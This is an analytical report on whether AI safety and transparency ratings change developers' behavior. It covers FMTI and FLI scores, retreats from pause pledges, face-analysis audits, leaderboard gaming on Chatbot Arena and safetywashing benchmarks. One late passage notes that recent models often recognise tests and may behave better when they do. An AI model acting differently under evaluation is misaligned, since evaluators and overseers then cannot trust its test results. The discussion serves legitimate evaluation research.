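The evidence is less clear on whether the low scores of 2023 had pushed companies to open up. If they had, the eight developers with an earlier score should have been well ahead of the six newcomers in 2024, but they led by only 1 point. This is a rough comparison, since the newcomers had all volunteered and could read the 2023 indicators first. Three of the six also released their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), compared with three of the other eight, and developers that do this tend to score higher. Still, the small gap suggests that the request for a report had more effect on disclosure than the earlier score. That would also be a performative effect, but it would last only while companies are willing to answer. Some companies told the raters that they took part because their own customers were asking about transparency.

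### Why they fell in 2025

Of the 17-point fall in the mean score, 11 points came from changes in which companies were rated. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 6 points on average, from 55 to 49. The five developers that left had averaged 63, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22.

Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the rest lost fewer than 10 each.

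The test had also become harder, so a company that published exactly what it had published in 2024 could still lose points. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team had rewritten, split or merged the rest. Wan and colleagues explain that a developer could once earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. To get credit for an evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, it had to release the code and prompts.

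But some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), but gave no figure in 2025. It also stopped reporting its computing power, energy use and emissions. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and, unlike with Llama 2, did not say which behaviors it restricted in the model. Mistral had replaced an open-weight flagship model with a closed one, which is as much a business decision as a decision about disclosure. Wan and colleagues present these as examples, not a full count, so it is hard to say how much of Meta's 29-point loss came from withdrawn information and how much from harder questions.

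Companies were also less willing to take part in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research center that runs the index, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. All seven that agreed in 2025 had also agreed the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses.

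The FMTI team wrote reports for six companies that had not submitted one, and these averaged 25 points. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54. Companies that decline to submit a report may be more secretive in general, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on public facts, such as whether the model's weights are available. The gap was smaller on these indicators, with the companies that declined averaging 3.5 points and the others 4.6. The companies that declined therefore seem somewhat less open, but much of the difference in total scores probably comes from information that only the company could have supplied.

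The newcomers' scores support the same conclusion. In 2024, all six newcomers wrote their own reports and scored about as well as the companies that had been scored before. In 2025, none of the four newcomers wrote their own reports, and they scored 28 points lower than the other companies.

The large companies in the index had similar scores. The five that belong to the industry's Frontier Model Forum scored between 31 and 46, and Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, but know of no evidence that it does. They think it more likely that large companies mainly want to avoid a very low rank. Amazon's rise from 12 points, the lowest score in 2023, fits that explanation. But these companies also have similar business interests. They can afford staff to write usage and privacy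 policies, which earn points, and they treat their data and computing power as trade secrets, so they might have ended up in the middle even if none of them cared about its rank.

### FLI's grades from 2025 to 2026

The table shows FLI's overall scores, out of 4.3, in its second, third and fourth editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
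| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Mean of the first seven | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

Six of the first seven companies improved between July and December 2025, and six of them then declined by July 2026. Some of this movement is probably due to changes in FLI's method. The number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 to 37, and the number of reviewers went from six to eight to seven.

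FLI also moved indicators between domains. In July 2025 it counted lobbying on AI laws under Governance and Accountability, and in December it counted policy engagement under Information Sharing. Google DeepMind's grade in the first domain rose from D to C-, and its grade in the second fell from B to C. The Future of Life Institute was urging the company to lobby less against state AI laws, so moving this one indicator may account for part of both changes. (Google DeepMind had also shared details of its whistleblowing policy, which would have helped its governance grade.)

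DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then lost most of the gain. The company had no published safety framework in any of the three editions. In December, FLI credited its employees with speaking more openly about severe risks and the company with helping to write standards, and the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires. These factors seem too small to explain the swing. If a score can move by more than half a point in this way, Meta's gain of 0.22 is not strong evidence of anything by itself.

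By July 2026, Meta had published a fuller safety framework and run more tests of its models, both internally and with outsiders. It had also answered FLI's survey, as FLI had recommended in December. Meta's biggest gain was in Information Sharing, the domain where answering the survey counts as an indicator.

xAI went the other way. It had answered the survey for every earlier edition but did not return it in 2026. Its grade in Information Sharing fell from C to D and its governance grade fell from D to F, and together these two changes account for about two thirds of its lost points. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions concern whistleblowing, which makes up most of the governance indicators. So part of xAI's fall may reflect missing answers and not worse practices. The reviewers did have other complaints, though. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and said that xAI's risk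 assessment had "gaping holes".

The number of survey respondents rose to five in December 2025, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered. FLI counted Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's answers as progress. There were also five respondents in July 2026, with Meta in place of xAI.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Several companies had promised in their safety frameworks to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped these pledges. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments from earlier versions of its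 framework.

These are the four highest-ranked companies in FLI's index. That is less odd than it sounds, because four of the other five have no published framework and so had no such pledge to weaken. But the grades did not clearly register the retreat. FLI grades frameworks with a set of indicators that SaferAI designed. (SaferAI's own scores are harder to compare over time, since it changed which documents it assesses.)

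| Company | Safety Frameworks grade, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade rose to B-, although one reviewer in the same edition said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, with clear definitions, levels of risk and outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures. The four indicators cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. None specifically measures whether the company has kept its earlier promises, so a company can earn a better grade by writing a more thorough framework, even if the new framework commits it to less.

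The rating probably didn't cause this. Competition is a much simpler explanation, and the new wording refers to competitors directly. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to stop first. FLI's grades did not put enough pressure on the companies to make them keep a promise that could lose them their lead.

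### Did companies act on the ratings?

One way to look for an effect is to check whether companies did what a rater advised. In the July 2025 edition of its ratings, the Future of Life Institute listed steps each company could take to raise its score. A year later, companies had taken some of those steps.

| FLI's advice in July 2025 | What FLI found in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared details or published related policies. xAI had not published one. |
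| xAI: improve its draft safety framework | xAI had published a fuller framework, but no procedure connected its danger thresholds to decisions about release. |
| Meta: assess risks more thoroughly | Meta had run more internal and external tests. Its grade in this domain rose from D to D+. |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek: publish a safety framework | Neither had done so. |
| All companies: publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | The reviewers found no credible plan at any of the leading companies. |

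Companies mostly followed the advice that they could satisfy by producing a document, and they did not always follow even that. This pattern is consistent with ratings changing easy decisions but not hard ones. It is also consistent with ratings having no effect, because companies do easy things more often anyway.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy shows how easily a rating could be credited with a change that had another cause. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy, and FLI told four others to match it. But FLI also reported that OpenAI had published the policy only after the press revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit criticism of the company. News coverage therefore seems to have prompted the original change. FLI may then have helped spread it by making OpenAI's policy a standard for others. Anthropic later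 published its policy too, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A company's decision to answer FLI's survey is easier to attribute to the rating, because there would be no survey without the rating. Meta's decision to answer in 2026 was almost certainly a response to FLI in some sense. Answering made Meta more open with FLI, but it may or may not have made Meta's models safer.

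The best evidence of an effect on disclosure comes from a single edition of the FMTI. In August and September 2025, the team sent all 13 companies their draft scores and invited them to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each. The mean score rose by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues say that nearly all of these changes came from the companies' responses, and a few from the team's efforts to score everyone consistently. Laws, lawsuits and competition had little time to change in those weeks, so they are unlikely to explain the gain. But some of the gain may only reflect corrections to the raters' mistakes, and the average does not separate those corrections from new information.

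Wan and colleagues also credit the index with some companies' new disclosures about how they protect their models' weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that 11 of 16 companies had made nothing public about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 FMTI, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures. The two studies cover different companies, so the numbers alone do not measure the improvement. But the raters dealt directly with the companies and were in a good position to know when a disclosure was new.

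All of these are changes in what companies say. FAR.AI's leaderboard could eventually test whether a rating changes a product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in July 2026 the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's failed. FAR.AI's minimum standard includes only defenses that other developers already use, so Google and xAI have a concrete target. Repeating the tests on their later models would show whether their safeguards had improved, and a new policy document would not be enough to pass.

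### Other explanations

Companies were also under other pressures to make the changes the raters wanted. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, companies voluntarily committed to writing safety frameworks, and FLI advised Z.ai to publish the one it had promised there. Several companies published fuller frameworks shortly before legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, which may also have prompted them. Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its framework, which matches a risk named in the EU's Code of Practice, a set of guidelines for complying with the AI Act.

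Companies that had signed the Code scored 11 points higher on the 2025 FMTI than those that had not. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code caused this, because it came out midway through their work and the EU was not yet enforcing penalties. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues do expect the AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward. If that happens, someone looking only at the scores could easily mistake the law's effect for the index's.

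Lawsuits and competition discourage developers from disclosing more. Copyright holders have sued several developers over their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case in 2025. A company that describes its data in detail may help future plaintiffs. Google told the FMTI team that figures on its computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect its competitive advantage.

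The ratings also overlap with the other causes. FLI gives credit for signing the EU Code and for the Seoul commitments, so a company that signs for legal or diplomatic reasons also gets a better grade. The FMTI team deliberately matched some of its 2025 indicators to the EU's template for describing training data, and one of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, was among the 13 experts who wrote the Code. Even a perfect record of when each company changed each practice would not separate a rating's influence from a law's when the rating rewards what the law requires.

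Falling scores do not show that a rating failed, because the same decline could occur whether the rating helped or hurt. The six companies in all three FMTI editions lost 11 points on average between 2024 and 2025. Suppose, ignoring the harder indicators, that lawsuits and competition would have reduced their transparency by 15 points if the index had never existed. Then the index prevented a 4-point loss. If the reduction would have been only 5 points, the index caused the other 6 points of the decline, perhaps by drawing attention to disclosures that the companies' lawyers then wanted to remove.

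Telling these cases apart would require comparing the rated companies with similar ones that nobody rated. Such companies are hard to find because raters choose the most prominent developers, so those left unrated are mostly smaller or less advanced. Companies that join the ratings late are a partial substitute. Mistral scored 0.33 when FLI first graded it in July 2026, while DeepSeek, graded for the third time, scored 0.47. We might expect a bigger gap if repeated grading had done much for DeepSeek, but two companies from different countries with different laws are far too few to settle the question.

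## Comparison and interview studies of named companies

The AI safety ratings have no good comparison group, but researchers found one for an older kind of AI product, face-analysis software. A 2018 audit of that software named three companies, and a follow-up study compared them with two companies the audit had left out. A separate study interviewed people inside internet and telecoms companies about how the companies had responded to a public ranking.

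### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (the company behind Face++), that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin, a much more even mix than in most test sets of the time. The products classified nearly every lighter-skinned man correctly but misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018 as *Gender Shades*.

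Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019, *Actionable Auditing*) ran the same test on these versions and on products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. The gap in the table is a product's error rate for the group it classified worst minus its error rate for the group it classified best, in percentage points. In 2018, all five products classified darker-skinned women worst.

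| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies cut their error rates by 18 to 30 points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. Any general improvement would have produced a similar pattern, because the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men. The comparison with Amazon is more informative. If better data or methods had been spreading through the industry that year, they should have reached Amazon too, since it is comparable in size to IBM and Microsoft. But Amazon's product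 still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and Microsoft described how it had changed its training data and testing. The companies could not have trained on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its product was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17% for the same group.

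However, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as fast as the audited companies. The researchers also chose the two deliberately rather than at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting its product to police forces, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and said it cared, yet its product still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps companies respond more to being named in an audit than to reading about one, or perhaps Kairos needed more time because it was small.

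Five companies is also a very small sample. All three named companies had smaller gaps than both unnamed companies, but if naming made no difference and the three had been chosen at random, this would still happen one time in ten.

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. By then Raji and Buolamwini had named Amazon, and Amazon had released a new version. Its gap had fallen from 31 points to 0.5, or two photographs in 400. Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. The earlier test of Amazon used photographs of members of parliament, so the size of its improvement is not exact, but Clarifai's result shows that the celebrity photographs were not easy for every product. Amazon was also under pressure from civil liberties groups and shareholders over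 its sales to police. Still, four named companies improved and two unnamed ones had large gaps, so naming companies probably at least sped up the repair.

### Effects beyond the audited task

Face-analysis products do more than guess gender, and Raji and colleagues tested four other tasks on the same photographs. These are the gaps between the best and worst groups, in percentage points:

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
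|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age to within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap between demographic groups on the task that the audits covered. But in classifying age, both did far worse for darker-skinned women than for the group they classified best. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may lead companies to fix only the audited tasks.

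The table partly supports that. Clarifai's smaller gap on age does not make it the better product, since it guessed only 55% of ages correctly, against Microsoft's 74%. Nobody had measured the age gaps before Gender Shades, so they could have been shrinking slowly, or growing because engineers had moved to the gender task. The results show only that near-perfect scores on gender did not bring near-perfect scores on age. The improvement on gender was narrow, but it was real and held up on new faces, so this is not quite teaching to the rating.

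The improvement may have been narrow even within the audited task. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on pictures of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. All the products guessed gender less accurately for women from South Asia and the West Indies. In Face++, the difference in accuracy between men and women reached 38.5 points for players from those places and 10 points for those from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa. The largest differences may come from pictures the researchers had blurred, masked or otherwise altered, so they can't be compared directly with the 3.6-point difference in 2018. But Gender Shades sorted people by gender and skin type, so a company could do well on that test without doing well on women from Bangladesh.

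The named companies' later decisions went beyond changes in accuracy. In 2018 Microsoft set up an internal committee on AI ethics and IBM published principles on trust and transparency. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft ruled out sales to police until Congress passed a law. The immediate cause was that month's protests for racial equality in the United States, but campaigners had been using the audit for two years by then. Shareholders and the American Civil Liberties Union cited it in a letter to Amazon, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. A low score gave people who wanted to restrict the technology evidence to cite, even though a company could improve its score just by making its product more accurate.

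Some lawmakers wanted to make results from audits like Gender Shades a condition for accrediting face-recognition products. Raji and colleagues, who included both original auditors, advised against treating such results as proof that a product was safe.

Companies often have to do more to improve an AI safety rating than they did to improve their Gender Shades results. Closing the gender gap made each product more accurate overall, which customers wanted anyway, and the companies seem to have done it largely with better data. Keeping a promise to stop training a model has no such commercial benefit, so the companies' quick response in 2018 is weak evidence that a poor safety grade could make them do it.

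### Kogen's study of Ranking Digital Rights

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is closer in form to an AI safety rating. It scores internet and telecoms companies on what they tell the public about privacy and freedom of expression, applying dozens of indicators to their published policies. In 2018 RDR hired Lauren Kogen, a communication researcher at Temple University, for an evaluation required by one of its funders, the US State Department. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2022) draws on that work.

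Kogen read RDR's internal documents and interviewed people at companies and civil society groups. Of the 22 companies in the index at the time, 15 had discussed their draft results with RDR and 11 agreed to an interview. Kogen took their willingness to spend this time as a sign that they cared about their scores. She also interviewed someone at a company outside the index. Eight of the 12 company interviewees said their company had changed its published policies to include disclosures RDR had asked for.

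The companies that agreed to talk were probably the ones that took the index most seriously. If the other 11 had changed nothing, the index would have influenced seven or eight companies out of 22, about a third. The people who talked also had reasons to slant their answers. Human rights staff might exaggerate the influence of an index that justifies their work, and they knew that RDR would score their companies again. Others might understate it, since changing a policy to win points sounds insincere.

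Carlo Manuel Drauth, who heads human rights work at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, says in Ranking Digital Rights' *Three Telecom Giants Take on Improved Human Rights Policies* that an accepted outside benchmark helps when arguing for policy changes to colleagues. The piece is the organization's own publicity, and Telefónica topped its ranking, but his account fits the idea that a rating helps employees who already want a change.

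The index made less difference to the activists who were supposed to use it. Kogen interviewed 14 civil society groups, nine of them American, from a list she had drawn up with RDR. Five were using the data as evidence of company wrongdoing or expected to. Some had shown it to companies to support the anecdotes they collected, and one said it made their advice, or their threat, more credible. But seven groups knew the index and thought it highly relevant, yet had hardly used it. When Kogen pressed them, several weren't sure why. Each edition contained more than 10,000 data points, and the groups wanted RDR to pick out the main findings for them. In her summary, *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (Ranking Digital Rights, 2022), Kogen argues that RDR could never write every story that activists need and should teach them to use the numbers themselves. FLI's letter grades avoid this problem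 but give activists much less information about any one practice.

Bommasani and colleagues call Kogen's study "a unique demonstration of an index's impact", but Kogen wrote that the extent of the impact was unclear and that her article did not try to measure it. The changes she reports are changes in disclosure. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) gives credit to a company that tells users when it removes their posts, but does not judge which posts it should remove. Kogen warns that such an index could lend legitimacy to a company that is open about harmful practices. The early changes did not lead to steady progress, and in April 2025 RDR announced that its new index showed "stagnation from Big Tech".

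### A better test for AI ratings

No comparable study of AI safety ratings seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is still the FMTI's 2024 comparison of newly scored developers with those it had scored before, which Bommasani and colleagues modelled on Raji and Buolamwini's design. But every developer in that comparison had volunteered, whereas Amazon and Kairos had no say in whether Raji and Buolamwini tested them.

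A study could compare companies just inside and just outside the set that a rater covers. Since FLI selects partly on model capability, companies that barely make its list should resemble those that barely miss it. A researcher would have to score both groups before the rating came out and again about a year later. Nobody scored Amazon and Kairos beforehand. With three companies in each group, every rated company would improve more than every unrated one by chance one time in 20. Another rater may cover a company that FLI leaves out, as the FMTI does with Amazon. A company outside every rating can still read the criteria and act on them, which would make the ratings' effect look smaller than it is.

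A rater could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. It could score 12 companies in private, pick six by lottery, publish their grades, and publish the rest a year later. If publication had no effect, all six companies with published grades would improve more than the other six in only one of 924 draws. But customers and lawmakers would have to wait a year for half of the grades, and the companies still waiting might start to prepare.

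A rater could also use the lottery to choose which indicators to publish. Suppose it wrote 40 indicators, published a random 20, and privately scored nine companies on all 40. If companies improved on the published 20 and stayed the same on the hidden ones, the rating's effect would be limited to what it published, as seems to have happened with face analysis. If they got worse on the hidden 20, they had probably moved effort away from them. Equal gains on both would suggest that either the rating or something else, such as a new law, had raised effort overall. The rater would have to score the hidden indicators using evidence it could find without asking the companies, because a survey question would reveal what was being measured.

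These designs need a separate measure of safety, and repeating FAR.AI's attacks on the companies' models would provide one. *Silent Revision* (2026), which sets out to measure undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks, might provide another. A researcher could compare how often rated and unrated companies weaken a promise without disclosing it. The comparison would also have to account for direct help from raters. For instance, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

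Interviews would still be useful, because a difference in scores cannot show who inside a company pushed for a change or what arguments they used. They would be more convincing than Kogen's if the evaluator did not work for the rater and if former employees and staff at unrated companies took part. Dated drafts and emails would help most, since they could show whether a company had planned a new policy before it saw its score.

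## Evidence that AI developers work to the measure

Because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies mostly on what companies disclose, it cannot grade everything that matters. For example, companies rarely say how well they protect their model weights from theft, so FLI looks instead at how they test their models for cybersecurity risks. FLI also says that by focusing on documented practices, it may undervalue safety culture. A company that wanted a better grade might therefore start by improving its documents, though how much this would raise its grade depends on the indicators.

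### Which indicators a company can meet on paper

These six indicators from FLI's July 2026 edition range from filling in a form to letting outsiders check the company's own tests.

| Indicator | What the company has to do | How many of the nine companies did it |
|---|---|---|
| FLI survey engagement | Answer 35 questions | 5 |
| Whistleblowing policy transparency | Publish the policy | 2 |
| Bug bounties | Pay outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems | 5, but xAI's program excludes model behavior |
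| External testing before release | Give outside experts access to the unreleased model | 4 |
| Human uplift trials | Run controlled experiments on whether the model helps people do dangerous things | 0 for current flagship models |
| Independent review of safety evaluations | Have outside experts check the company's own tests | 0 |

A company can meet the first two with a document alone. A bug bounty costs money, but not much for companies of this size. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal method of defeating its safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one. xAI pays for ordinary security flaws but excludes safety problems in the model's behavior, so its bounty program does little for this indicator.

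External testing takes time and requires a company to give up some control. OpenAI gave its testers up to three weeks with GPT-5.5, and they need its approval to publish their findings before the release. OpenAI also told FLI that its own staff were already using the model widely before the tests finished. Uplift trials take more work because they need human participants and a control group. Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has mentioned none since GPT-5. FLI's indicator evidently did not give either company enough reason to repeat them.

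By a rough count, a company could satisfy 14 of the 37 indicators mostly by writing, signing or filing something. Four of these concern its safety framework, five its voluntary pledges and reports, two its published technical specifications, two its whistleblowing policy and one its strategy for controlling very advanced AI. Some of these documents, especially the control strategy, are hard to write well. FLI partly guards against empty whistleblowing policies with a separate indicator on how a company treats staff who speak up. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

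SaferAI has no such check, so a company could in principle meet all 65 of its criteria on paper.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that AI developers pursue a score comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by capability. It shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks them to vote for the better one. Each model gets a score based on these votes, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Companies care about their scores because the press and the industry follow the ranking closely. FLI also uses the ranking to help decide which companies to rate.

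*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers had entered many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and could then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

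A company can raise its score through luck alone by entering several identical copies of a model and keeping the best result. If each copy's score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 10 copies would score on average about 16 points above the model's true level, and the best of 27 about 20 points above it. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

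LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of those two scores overlap. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher score benefits from this kind of noise. LMArena's better argument is that users keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky lead fades. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, though they give inconsistent figures (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another). As LMArena says, those figures depend on the size of the differences between versions assumed in the simulation.

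Developers can still gain an advantage on a leaderboard that collects new votes by entering a version that suits the voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4, labelled "experimental", that ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version did not give the same expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena said the experimental version appeared to be optimised for human approval. Despite the label, many users had assumed that the ranking applied to the public version.

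LMArena argues that private testing benefits everyone because it helps developers find their best models. This argument is fair if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. But voters may prefer a longer and friendlier answer to a more accurate one, in which case the company is optimizing for the rating rather than for quality.

### Training on test material

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer could gain by training on data from the leaderboard. They trained a small model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena contests. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

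| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against the Llama model on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while performance on general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena objects that an AI judge scored ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, reporting a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard rankings and the leaderboard's.

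The experiment shows that a developer could raise its score this way, but not that any developer did. Some developers had the opportunity, because those that connect their own models to the Arena receive the prompts users send to those models, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. Researchers at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, led the study. They disclose this and say that their experience with the leaderboard motivated the study.

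The organisers have since changed some rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that a developer tested privately gets only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address lucky scores and cases like Llama 4's, but developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and limiting developers to perhaps three private versions at a time.

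### Safety benchmarks that measure something else

A company can also look safer without special effort on safety if the test rewards general ability. To check how often this happens, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety benchmarks.

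Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers use to measure alignment (how well a model does what people want), had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. So a company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

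If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a reader can't tell from a score whether the company did anything for safety beyond building a better model. The benchmark may still be useful, because a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. The correlation also doesn't show that any company misled anyone. Many people would not count a vote on which chatbot gives the better answer as a safety test.

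Raters have responded to this problem. FLI says it uses benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, where many of Ren's co-authors work, partly because scores on them have a low correlation with capability. Newer models also do not always do better on safety tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine newer models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell for five of the newer models and rose for four. The largest increase was 22.8 percentage points, for xAI's Grok.

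The choice of scoring formula can matter as much as the choice of test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one test, R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labelled everything unsafe would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct. The test's main score combines these two rates as 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), which is 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

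How closely safety scores tracked capability also depended on the formula used to calculate them. R-Judge's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of 0.16.

Wang and colleagues found that safety tests ranked the same models differently. Among the 18 models evaluated on three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and last at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm scores a model that tries a harmful task and fails the same as one that refuses, which may be why such a small model came first. A company that can choose which result to advertise has a good chance of finding one that makes its model look safe.

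Another difficulty is that recent models often identify a situation as a likely test. If they behave better when they do, a rating based on tests may be a weaker guide to their behavior in ordinary use. Some developers and outside testers now check for this. According to FLI's evidence sheets, Google DeepMind read through transcripts for signs of it, and the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for it in Meta's model. Unlike in the leaderboard cases, the company may not have intended this effect, but a rater still has to ask whether a high score would hold up outside the test.

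### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company that came last in FLI's July 2026 ranking, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, so its customers can run the models themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. It also sees a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

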